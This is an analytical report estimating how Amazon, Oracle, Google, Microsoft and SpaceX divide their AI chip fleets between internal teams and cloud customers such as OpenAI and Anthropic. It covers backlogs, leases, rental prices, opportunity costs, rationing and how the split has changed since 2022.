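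Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. Engineers need accelerators to train the software that guides such robots. But the number of robots is a poor measure of how many data center chips they use, because a robot can do some of its computing on board.

The shopping assistant and advertising would together use about 280,000 H100e. That would leave around 320,000 of the 0.6 million in the table for Nova, the Alexa voice assistant, the warehouses and everything else. This split is plausible, but most of the 280,000 comes from assuming that Amazon's advertising resembles Meta's. If it doesn't, either Amazon's model developers or its customers had more chips.

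Amazon's own teams compete with AWS's customers for chips. S&P Global reported in March 2026 that demand from customers and internal teams exceeded supply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hood and Pichai have described who gets chips first at their companies, but Jassy has mostly talked to investors about customers. In July he said Amazon still wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand, even after it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion.

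By late October, customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to Jassy's remarks in Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026). Amazon's own teams could still get new chips before 2028, since Amazon may set some aside for them before it counts what it can sell. Jassy also said on the October call that Amazon was saving "a fair bit of capacity" while it planned very large deals as far ahead as 2029, so its biggest customers hadn't taken everything.

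### New chips and new contracts in 2026

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales grew 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking them up almost as fast.

One chip every 14 seconds is about 2.25 million chips a year. Amazon would be adding 1.5 million H100e a year if they were all Trainium2s, or 5.7 million if they were all GB200s. Its whole fleet at the end of 2025 was about 2.5 million H100e. Even if customers take most of the new chips, Amazon's own teams could have far more than they did a year ago.

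The $220 billion of capital spending doesn't show how many chips Amazon is adding, because it also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Epoch AI finds Amazon's capital spending harder to interpret than Microsoft's or Meta's because a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

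AWS's backlog shows that customers have claims on a growing amount of future capacity. It was $200 billion in September 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It had reached $496 billion by June 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, and $578 billion by September.

Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion is 19% of the latest figure, according to Sean. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be $11 billion a year, or 6% of the $184 billion a year that AWS now brings in. Anthropic's share of the AI chips is much larger than either percentage, because AWS also sells a lot of ordinary computing and storage.

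Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips is set to grow. Under the April agreement, Amazon aimed to bring another gigawatt of Trainium capacity online for Anthropic in 2026. With Trainium2 chips, that would be about 750,000 H100e, slightly more than Anthropic's estimated total at Amazon in December 2025. Anthropic's share of the fleet would still fall if Amazon's running chips more than doubled in that time. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), so it may later move some work out of Amazon's.

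OpenAI is also a customer, but it signed with Amazon in February 2026, so its use probably explains little of how Amazon's chips were divided at the end of 2025. In October, Amazon listed OpenAI among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements since July, but didn't give the size of OpenAI's agreement.

Customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium by the first-quarter call, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Even if all of Anthropic's $110.0 billion was for Trainium, other customers had promised at least $115 billion, and much of that seems likely to have come from OpenAI. Customers had also reserved nearly all of Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, which leaves little for Amazon's own teams unless Amazon counts them as customers.

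AWS also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. By October, Bedrock offered several versions of GPT-6, and AWS was previewing an OpenAI-powered service that businesses use to build AI agents. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier.

As on Azure, OpenAI's published totals probably leave out the chips that serve these models. Subtracting only OpenAI's own rentals from Amazon's fleet would therefore count those chips as Amazon's internal use.

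According to 鲍, Amazon also plans to offer Trainium chips outside AWS at the end of 2027 because customers keep asking for them. If Amazon sells some to other companies, an analyst who still counts every Trainium chip as Amazon's will overstate its internal share, as can already happen with Google's TPUs.

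## How Oracle divides its fleet

Oracle owned just over 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and trains no frontier model. It doesn't publish how it divides its chips, but its own AI work probably uses only a few percent of those it has running, and customers rent the rest. Epoch AI describes cloud rental as the primary use of Oracle's chips, but doesn't say the same of Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

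### Oracle's own AI work

Oracle's older business is selling databases and business software for work such as accounting, hiring and keeping hospital records. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to May 2026, describes AI features throughout these products. One version of the database uses machine learning to tune itself and detect faults. Customers can also choose which large language model to use with their data. Oracle has brought Google's Gemini models into its business applications, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, so some of the AI work in these products may not run on Oracle's chips.

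The only published figure that helps measure this work is for Fusion, Oracle's main set of applications for large companies. AI features in Fusion used 900 billion tokens in the quarter that ended in August 2026, or about 6.8 million a minute. At Google's approximate rate of tokens per chip, Oracle would need about 400 H100e. Even if the true number is ten times higher, Fusion would use less than 1% of Oracle's chips.

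The figure leaves out Oracle's other software and the computing its engineers use to develop AI features. Oracle spent $10.3 billion on research and development in the year to May 2026, $412 million more than the year before, and attributes the increase mainly to staff and computer equipment. If the whole increase had gone to AI chips at $1 per H100e-hour, it would have paid for 47,000 H100e for the year. The actual increase in chips was surely smaller, but Oracle doesn't say how much computing its engineers already had, so 47,000 isn't a firm upper limit on their total use.

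Under the revenue test, Oracle's internal share could be even lower, because Oracle reports sales of its business applications as cloud revenue. Under the model test, any feature that runs on Gemini or another outside model doesn't count as internal. The control test would give a higher share, because it also counts the models that Oracle hosts for cloud customers, though the number of chips those models need is unknown.

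### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

In September 2025, Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, named OpenAI, xAI and Meta among the companies that had signed contracts for its cloud (AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*). Oracle doesn't name the customers behind its large contracts in its filings, and it hasn't published the value of its contracts with xAI or Meta. xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s, which would be about 2% of the computing power Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

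OpenAI uses the Abilene campus, which had received more than 96,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by December 2025, according to Converge Digest. That is about 243,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so OpenAI was probably using at least that much of Oracle's computing capacity around the end of the year.

Oracle's accounts suggest a maximum for how much computing capacity OpenAI was renting from it in December 2025. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, so OpenAI paid it less than $6.7 billion. That would rent about 450,000 H100e for a year at $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is roughly what OpenAI seems to have been paying overall. The fiscal year's midpoint is the end of November, so the average for the year is a reasonable guide to December. If OpenAI was paying Oracle a lower price, the maximum would be higher.

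| End of 2025 | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Oracle owned | just over 1 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Of these, running | 0.8 million | assumed installation time of one quarter |
| OpenAI | 0.24–0.45 million | Abilene deliveries; Oracle's revenue |
| Oracle's own work | up to about 0.05 million | guess from tokens and research spending |
| **Other customers** | **0.3–0.56 million** | subtraction |

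OpenAI therefore had between 30% and 56% of Oracle's running chips, similar to its estimated 44% share of Microsoft's. The range also fits the assumption that OpenAI ran 70% of its computing on Microsoft's chips, which would leave Oracle, CoreWeave and any other suppliers to provide about 520,000 H100e.

Oracle's revenue is large enough that customers could have been renting every AI chip it had running. At $1.70 an hour each, 0.8 million H100e would bring in about $12 billion a year. Oracle reported cloud infrastructure revenue of $4.9 billion for the quarter that ended in February 2026, a rate of almost $20 billion a year. The remaining $8 billion or so would have to come from databases, storage and ordinary computing, which seems plausible.

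Abilene has grown since then. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said in September 2026 that Oracle had delivered another 131,000 GPUs there in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before (Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). The deliveries from those two quarters and the first 96,000 add up to at least 296,000 GPUs, not counting any that arrived between December and February. If all of them were GB200s, they would amount to about 750,000 H100e and draw about 620 megawatts. Magouyrk said six of the eight buildings were finished, with a combined capacity of 618 megawatts.

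OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Abilene campus. By this estimate, Abilene has about 37 times the computing power of the cluster xAI used for Grok 2 two years earlier. Oracle's next site of similar scale, Shackelford, was due to receive its first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, within weeks of late November.

### The backlog

Press reports, such as Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*, put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion. Neither company has confirmed this. In *Oracle, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements and found nothing that assigns any of Oracle's backlog to OpenAI.

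Oracle's filings contain what looks like such a contract. On June 30, 2025, Oracle disclosed that it had signed a cloud agreement with an unnamed customer worth more than $30 billion a year from the fiscal year that begins in June 2027. Its backlog rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025, a figure implied by its later results, to a reported $455 billion at the end of August. A $300 billion contract would account for nearly all of the increase, although Oracle signed other large contracts in the same months.

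If the press figure of $300 billion is right and Oracle has still delivered almost none of OpenAI's contract, that contract made up 66% of Oracle's backlog in August 2025 and 45% of the $664 billion that Oracle (2026) reported a year later. The share fell because Oracle signed contracts with other customers, or more contracts with OpenAI that the $300 billion doesn't include.

A customer can account for less than a tenth of Oracle's revenue but close to half of its backlog. Revenue covers the past year, while much of the backlog is for data centers that Oracle hasn't finished. Oracle warns investors that it depends on several large customers for some cloud services, and some customers have a lot of debt and might not pay.

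### Chips that customers supply

In September 2025, Catz said that Oracle didn't own its data center buildings but did own the equipment inside them (CRN Asia's *Oracle Q1 earnings*). Oracle no longer always owns the GPUs. By December, it was describing contracts under which customers bring their own chips. In March 2026, Oracle said that since the previous quarter it had signed more than $29 billion of contracts in which customers fund the new capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

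In some of these contracts, the customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the GPUs. In others, the customer buys the GPUs and Oracle installs and runs them. Oracle (2026) said in June that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts came to $75 billion, equal to 12% of its backlog at the time, but didn't give separate totals for the two. Most of the $30 billion or more in AI contracts it signed over the following quarter also used one of these arrangements.

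Customers who prepay help finance the chips, but Oracle still owns them. Oracle's capital spending was $28.45 billion in the quarter to August 2026. Oracle also gives a lower figure of $17.97 billion, which subtracts customers' prepayments and, as capefearadvisors points out, some short-term financing, so customers paid for at most 37% of the total. Some prepayments arrive so far ahead of delivery that accounting rules treat them partly as loans from customers, on which Oracle records interest.

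Chips that customers supply are harder to assign to a fleet. Suppose Oracle's data centers run 100 chips, of which customers bought 20 and Oracle's own teams use two. Oracle's internal share is 2% of the 100 chips it runs, or 2.5% of the 80 it owns. Excluding the customers' chips hardly changes the share, but it shrinks the fleet by a fifth. If Meta had bought the 20 chips, an analyst who added the chips in Oracle's data centers to those Nvidia sold to Meta would count them twice.

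Oracle says it delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers between the end of May and September 10, 2026. If they were all GB200s, they would come to about 760,000 H100e, three quarters of Oracle's owned fleet at the end of 2025. But Oracle doesn't say how many of those GPUs the customers had bought, so adding them all to its owned fleet could overstate its growth.

When a contract ends, Oracle can rent out prepaid chips again. A customer that supplied its own chips could presumably take them away, leaving Oracle with the space and the power.

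### A limit on new financing

Oracle has relied on customers' money partly because it is short of cash. Its free cash flow, the cash its operations produce minus capital spending, was negative $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026. In the following quarter it was negative $5 billion, even though cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% to $7.4 billion.

At its investor day on October 28, 2026, Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new funding before the end of its 2030 fiscal year (ServerNews, 2026, *Oracle исчерпала многомиллиардный лимит на привлечение заёмных средств*) and set a target of $30 billion in free cash flow (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). Within a week, it announced plans to raise the full $20 billion, half from bonds and half from new shares. Its share price fell, which Hess (2026, *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and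 bonds as concerns grow*) took as a sign that investors were growing wary of the hyperscalers' debts.

The timing of Oracle's November offerings was more of a surprise than the total. In June, Oracle had said it would raise about $40 billion during the fiscal year but didn't expect to issue more debt in 2026. It had sold $20 billion of shares by September, and the November offerings made up the rest.

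On November 20, Oracle said it had all the funding needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, including financing from suppliers. It expects to generate positive free cash flow from the second half of the fiscal year that ends in May 2028, and to fund further growth itself from the following fiscal year. Until then, if it keeps to the limit, any large project it hasn't already planned for would have to rely on customers, suppliers or cuts elsewhere.

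### Could Oracle train a frontier model?

Oracle has enough hardware for its own AI work. It had 0.8 million H100e running at the end of 2025, not far short of the 0.97 million that DeepMind had for research, training and Google's consumer products. Oracle could also move its chips to other work quickly, since its management says it can reassign AI capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to Rallies.

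But customers are already using almost all of the fleet. Magouyrk said GPU utilization was 97.9% in the quarter to August 2026. If he meant the share of GPUs that customers were renting, the other 2.1% would be 17,000 H100e in a fleet of 0.8 million, or 34,000 in a fleet twice that size. That is about as much as xAI used for Grok 2, but the spare chips are probably scattered across many sites and idle only between customers.

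Oracle could keep chips for itself as contracts expire, but it would mostly get old ones. Most of the GPUs up for renewal that quarter were at least four years old, so they probably predate the H100. Customers rented them at prices 20% higher than before.

New chips would be more useful, and Oracle is adding them quickly. If the 300,000 GPUs it delivered over the summer were GB200s, setting aside 5% of them would have given Oracle about 38,000 H100e. However, it has already promised much of its future capacity. AlphaSense reports that Oracle expects to turn about half of its backlog into revenue within three years, or roughly $110 billion a year. Its total revenue in its last fiscal year was $67.4 billion, so Oracle has to install far more chips to deliver what it has sold.

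Oracle would also lose the rent on any chips it used for training. A company of its size could afford to give up the rent on 20,000 H100e. For 500,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour each, the lost rent would be $7.4 billion a year, almost three quarters of its research budget, not including researchers' pay. So Oracle could probably train a model on the scale of Grok 2, but not compete with the labs that rent from it unless it gave up a large part of its cloud business.

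If OpenAI failed to pay, Oracle could be left with a large block of modern chips, enough to train a frontier model, but it would have lost much of the income meant to pay for them. It would also still owe rent on data centers under long leases, and Oracle warns in its annual report that it might not find another use for those data centers on acceptable terms. If demand were as strong as it was in September, Oracle would probably look for another customer before using the chips itself.

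## Why firms rent out chips that their own teams want

When an owner rents out chips, it soon starts earning a fairly certain amount. If its own researchers use the chips instead, they may produce a better model that earns more than the rent a year or two later, or they may not. In March 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described a similar range of investments, from those with near-term, fairly certain returns to early experiments, as the self-driving car business Waymo was five or ten years ago. According to Alphabet's transcript, she treated Gemini as a foundation for the whole company. That makes its return hard to calculate, because one model can bring in money through Search, Cloud and subscriptions.

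### The rent lost to a training run

The lost rent is easier to calculate. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100e for 90 days:

100,000 H100e × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million H100e-hours

In August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.96 for a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, according to SemiAnalysis surveys that Epoch AI cites. Adjusted for speed, prices ranged from $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. At the midpoint of $1.45, the company gives up about $313 million in rent by keeping the chips.

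Prices have risen since then. One-year contracts for H100s went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, as reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI presumes they are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and counts them as about 280,000 H100e. A month has about 730 hours, so the price is:

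$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730) = $4.50 per H100e-hour

| Basis for the price | Per H100e-hour | Rent lost to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year contracts, August 2025 | $1.45 | $313 million |
| One-year H100 contracts, October 2025 | $1.70 | $367 million |
| One-year H100 contracts, March 2026 | $2.35 | $508 million |
| Google's lease from SpaceX, from October 2026 | $4.50 | about $970 million |

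The last price, about $11.50 per GPU-hour, is probably too high for most chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 in November 2026 for the newest chips rented without a long contract, though this is a little low for the comparison because it includes a chip for gaming PCs. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX also seems cheaper, at $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026). That is about $3.10 per H100e-hour if all the GPUs outside Colossus 1 are Blackwells. For a typical owner in 2026, $500–700 million seems a safer estimate of the lost rent.

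Rental prices normally cover the building, electricity and maintenance as well as the chip. The owner pays for all of these whoever uses the chips, so if it keeps the chips, it gives up nearly the whole rental price, not just the profit. This loss doesn't appear in the owner's accounts. If an H100e costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour, as Epoch AI thinks, Google would record a cost of less than $216 million for the run. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up an opportunity cost, and Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* applies the term to the GPUs that Microsoft kept from Azure.

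Ninety days is also too short to measure the cost of a research program. An owner can't rent out chips on a three-year contract if its researchers need them for three months of every year, and labs use most of their research computing for experiments outside the final training run. An owner that keeps 100,000 H100e for its own use for a full year gives up $1.3 billion in rent at the 2025 price, or $3.9 billion at SpaceX's price. An owner with a million H100e to rent out would probably earn less per H100e, because it would have to find many more customers.

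To be worth $313 million in lost rent, a training run has to promise a good deal more than that. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of success, the payoff would come after two years, and the company wants a return of 15% a year (all invented numbers). The payoff then has to be at least:

$313 million × 4 × 1.15² = $1.7 billion

At SpaceX's price, it has to be $5.1 billion. So when rents rise, an owner has to be more optimistic about its own models to justify keeping the same number of chips.

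### Contracts signed years ahead

A company commits a chip to a customer when it signs the contract, so long contracts limit how quickly it can shift chips to its own teams. Suppose a company has 100 chips. Its own teams use 40, and customers rent 60 on five-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times, so 12 chips come back each year. Over the next year the company doubles its fleet, but customers have already booked 70 of the 100 new chips. Even if its own teams get all 12 returning chips and all 30 unbooked ones, they will have 82 of the 200 chips, which raises their share from 40% to only 41%.

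Owners accept this partly because rents can fall. According to Epoch AI, one-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023, a little over $2 in 2024 and $1.70 in October 2025. An owner that signed a five-year contract in 2023 avoided that fall, but one that signed for three years in August 2025 missed the rise that followed. Long contracts also make it cheaper to borrow for new data centers, as Hayden (2025) points out about neoclouds in *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads*.

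SpaceX has kept more freedom to take back the chips it rents out. Its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes using its chips for its own models, such as Grok 5, while renting out some of its capacity. Either side can end the Google lease on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, and Anthropic's lease has a similar clause. According to capefearadvisors, Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked Anthropic for the short lease term and "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce.

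But Google can end the contract too, so SpaceX may not receive the full total of about $30 billion. Capefearadvisors calculates that Google has firmly committed to at most $5.5 billion, and only if SpaceX delivers the GPUs.

### Stakes in outside labs

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. An owner with a stake in its customer gets the rent plus a share of whatever the customer gains from using the chips:

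owner's return from renting = *R* + *s* × (*V* − *R*)

Here *R* is the rent, *s* is the owner's stake in the outside lab and *V* is what the chips are worth to the lab. Suppose the chips for the 90-day run are worth $1 billion to the lab, and the owner holds 15% of the lab. The owner gets $313 million in rent and about $103 million through its stake. To justify keeping the chips, its own researchers would have to produce more than $416 million of value, compared with $313 million if it had no stake.

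The formula leaves out competition. If Claude improves, Google's stake in Anthropic becomes more valuable, but some customers may leave Gemini. With a 15% stake, Google comes out ahead on the improvement only if it loses less than 15 cents of its own profit for every dollar Anthropic gains.

A stake in a rival lab also protects a cloud company if its own lab falls behind. In August 2026, Stratechery described Google's second-quarter results as seeming to confirm "the Anthropic hedge". If DeepMind does badly while Anthropic does well, Google still earns rent on its chips and a share of Anthropic's gains. This gives Google a reason to rent out some of its chips, but not all of them, since renting out all of them would make it depend on a lab it doesn't control.

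### Revenue that investors can see

Investors see rental revenue long before they can judge the value of research. If an owner rents out the 100,000 H100e for 90 days at $1.45 an hour, it reports $313 million of revenue. If its own researchers use them instead, it reports no revenue from them and has about the same costs. This difference was the background to Amy Hood's remark that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all of Microsoft's new GPUs.

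SpaceX shows how quickly rental income can change a company's results. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and it made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Computing leases contributed to these results, along with Grok and the acquisition of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

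Signed contracts also help a company defend its spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion and had committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Those purchases include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. The backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, so not all of it comes from independent customers.

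It is hard to tell how much investors influence the way firms divide their chips. Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai have both said they gave up cloud revenue to keep chips for their own teams, which suggests investor pressure has limits.

### Customers for a new chip

Amazon and Google have another reason to want outside customers, because they design their own chips. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a few thousand or a million:

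cost per chip = design cost ÷ number of chips + manufacturing cost

Suppose the design costs $2 billion, again an invented number. If the company's own teams need 500,000 chips, the design adds $4,000 to the cost of each one. If customers take another 500,000, it adds $2,000, and the company saves $1 billion on the chips its own teams use.

Renting out chips to help cover their design cost matters more to Amazon than to Google, whose own products need enough TPUs to spread that cost widely. Anthropic probably used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. Without Anthropic, Amazon would have had to find other customers or spread the design cost over far fewer chips. Amazon might not have built some of the chips it rents out if its own teams were the only users, so renting them out doesn't always take chips away from those teams.

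### How easily chips can move

A firm loses less by renting out a chip if it can get the chip back quickly. It can also keep the chip busy around the clock, as Ashkenazi said Google tries to do. If Google's researchers need 100 chips at their busiest but only 70 on average, short-term customers or Google's own products can use the 30 that are free on average.

However, some chips are more useful to customers than to a firm's own teams. DeepMind trains Gemini on TPUs, while many customers want Nvidia GPUs, so Google gives up less research by renting out a GPU than by renting out a TPU of the same speed. A large training run also needs many chips in one place with fast connections between them. Ten thousand spare GPUs across 50 sites can handle customers' queries but can't easily replace a training cluster. Hayden argues that most of the hyperscalers' older equipment isn't suited to frontier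 development, which is one reason the hyperscalers rent from neoclouds.

### Leasing from other companies

When a chip owner's teams and customers both want more chips, it can lease some from another company instead of building more data centers, which takes too long. *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that studies of a new grid connection can take six to twelve months, and a new substation another two or three years. Bajarin expects a shortage of power until at least 2030, so companies that already have power and working chips can charge extra.

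Google leased GPUs from SpaceX to serve its cloud customers. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the agreement would help it meet demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. SpaceX had until September 30 to provide the GPUs. If it was more than a month late, Google could cancel or take fewer GPUs for a lower fee, according to The Star's *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Alphabet's management has called its outside capacity a bridge, according to Bajarin, who expects Google to rely on it less as more of its own capacity comes online.

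The lease suggests how much Google values the chips it keeps. Google agreed to pay $4.50 per H100e-hour rather than move some of its own teams' TPUs to customers, even though its own chips probably cost less than $1 per H100e-hour. This would be weaker evidence if the customers needed Nvidia GPUs, but *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026) describes the GPUs as hardware for Gemini, which also runs on TPUs. Google may also have paid extra because it can cancel the lease, whereas taking chips from a research project can waste months of work.

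In September 2025, Microsoft signed a contract worth $17.4 billion, and possibly $19.4 billion, to lease chips from the neocloud Nebius. Hayden reports that the capacity is for Microsoft's internal AI team and will come mostly from a 300-megawatt data center in New Jersey. If Microsoft pays the $17.4 billion over five years at $1.45 per H100e-hour, it will get about 270,000 H100e. With a typical mix of Nvidia chips, 300 megawatts would run a similar number, about 280,000 H100e. Either number is about a quarter of what Microsoft's own teams seem to have had in the company's own fleet at the end of 2025.

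Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI while leasing chips from other companies for its own researchers. One explanation is that its customers' contracts cover most of a chip's useful life, so the rent will cover the chip's cost. Microsoft's model developers want the newest chips and may not want them for long. Hayden argues that by leasing, hyperscalers get training capacity sooner and leave another company with the risk that the GPUs lose their value.

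Microsoft has also leased from CoreWeave for years and accounted for about 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Hayden. In the first quarter of 2026, a customer that Epoch AI thinks is almost certainly Microsoft provided 45% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, or about $900 million. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 240,000 H100e for the quarter, equal to 9% of the chips Microsoft owned and had running at the end of 2025. The number would be lower if Microsoft signed its contracts when prices were higher.

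### Chips owned and chips available

Because of these leases, the chips a company owns are not the same as the chips it can use:

chips for its own teams = owned chips running + leased chips − chips that customers use

Suppose a company runs 100 of its own chips and leases 10 more. If customers use 60 of the 110, 50 are left for the company's own teams. The company can give the leased chips to customers, as Google said it would, or to its own researchers, as Microsoft did with the chips it leased from Nebius.

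| | Customers get the leased chips | Own teams get the leased chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips that own teams use | 50 | 40 |
| Leased chips that own teams use | 0 | 10 |
| All chips that own teams use | 50 | 50 |
| **Internal share of owned chips** | **50%** | **40%** |
| **Internal share of all available chips** | **45%** | **45%** |

The researchers have 50 chips in both cases, but the share of owned chips used internally differs by ten percentage points. An analyst who counts only owned chips would conclude that the second company favors its customers more.

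SpaceX, by contrast, owns chips that its own lab can't use. It agreed to provide Google with 280,000 H100e, a fifth of the 1.4 million that Epoch AI estimates SpaceX had at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Some arrangements involve three companies. Hayden describes one in which CoreWeave supplies capacity to Google, which provides it to OpenAI through its own cloud platform.

Bajarin writes that hyperscalers often prefer to lease only a building with power and put their own chips in it. Those chips are part of the owned fleet, even though the building is leased. At the end of September, Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that hadn't started, according to Rijo, but that total doesn't show how many chips Alphabet will lease.

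### Rationing

An owner that can't lease enough extra computing has to limit what some users get. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google had restricted Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't provide as much computing as Meta wanted. The limits affected several customers, especially Meta, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. The account relies at least partly on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment.

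Cloud companies can ration hosted models more easily than rented chips. A customer that has leased 10,000 GPUs can expect to get all of them, but Google can limit how many requests it accepts from a Gemini customer unless it has promised a minimum. In a shortage, the customers with the weakest contractual guarantees may therefore lose capacity, even if the cloud company would earn more from them than from customers with older, cheaper contracts.

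The limits fit Pichai's rule that research comes first, but Google may also have needed the chips for other customers. It had signed the SpaceX lease about three weeks before the report appeared, and SpaceX had until the end of September to provide all the GPUs.

A company that rations its chips can lose future sales as well as current ones. Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta was already moving this work to Muse Spark, a newer model of its own, to depend less on outside suppliers, and Google's limits gave it another reason to do so. Google may not get that business back when it has more chips.

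## How the split has changed since 2022

Google's published split of its AI chips starts in 2025. For earlier years, and for the other three companies, the best available measure compares the chips used by the big outside labs with the chips the four companies owned. OpenAI and Anthropic together used at most about 16% of the four fleets at the end of 2024 and at most about 24% a year later. The evidence for 2022 and 2023 is mainly a few known clusters and some press reports.

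### 2022 and 2023

Google began using TPUs in its own data centers in 2015 and renting them out in 2018. In 2022, most TPUs were probably still doing Google's own work, since no large outside lab was known to depend on them. Anthropic named Google as its cloud provider in February 2023. Google gave no figure for the split in 2022 or 2023, so "mainly internal" is only a reasonable guess.

The amounts of computing were small by later standards. Google trained PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs, or about 850 H100e at Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.14 H100e per chip. The same sales data add up to about 207,000 H100e of TPUs between October 2022 and the end of 2023. If Google also bought 8% of the chips Nvidia sold outside China, it owned at least 300,000 H100e by the end of 2023, about two thirds of it in TPUs.

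In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's use alone. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was using 0.2 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Analysts estimate that Microsoft bought 21% of Nvidia's chips in 2024. If it bought the same share in 2022 and 2023, it owned about 250,000 H100e by the end of 2023, and OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 40% of them. A forum analysis, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, uses a lower estimate of Microsoft's purchases, 150,000 H100s in 2023. Adding a fifth of Nvidia's older A100s to that figure would put OpenAI's share closer to half.

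Both percentages are probably somewhat high, because Microsoft was already renting chips from other companies. CoreWeave, whose dominant customer was Microsoft, had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

New chips were very scarce when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s worldwide that quarter and 57,000 the next, and was selling 422,000 a quarter by the end of 2023.

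The Information reported in March 2023 that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own teams to have enough for the new Bing chatbot and AI features in Office. A month later, it reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all limiting the number of AI servers that outside developers could rent. Google merged its two main AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, which at least left fewer groups competing for its chips. Business Insider later reported that Amazon's retail business was short of GPUs in 2024, and that teams had to justify their requests by the return they expected.

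These reports don't show which way the split moved. When Microsoft takes GPUs from one internal team and gives them to Bing, its internal share stays the same. If it also turns away cloud customers, that share might rise, but the reports don't include chip counts. They do show that both internal teams and customers were short of chips from early 2023, well before the large contracts of 2025.

### The fleets and the labs at the end of each year

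Estimates are much better from the end of 2024. The table gives computing in H100e except where it says otherwise.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | disclosed |
| OpenAI's use | 0.10 million | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | estimated from power |
| Anthropic's use | no estimate | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | estimated from spending (2024) and power (2025) |
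| Google's owned fleet | at least 0.3 million | 1.36 million | 4.98 million | Epoch AI; 2023 inferred from sales |
| Four owners' combined fleets | no estimate | about 3.7 million | about 12 million | Epoch AI; 2024 inferred |
| **Two labs' use, as a share of the four fleets** | | **at most 16%** | **at most 24%** | division |
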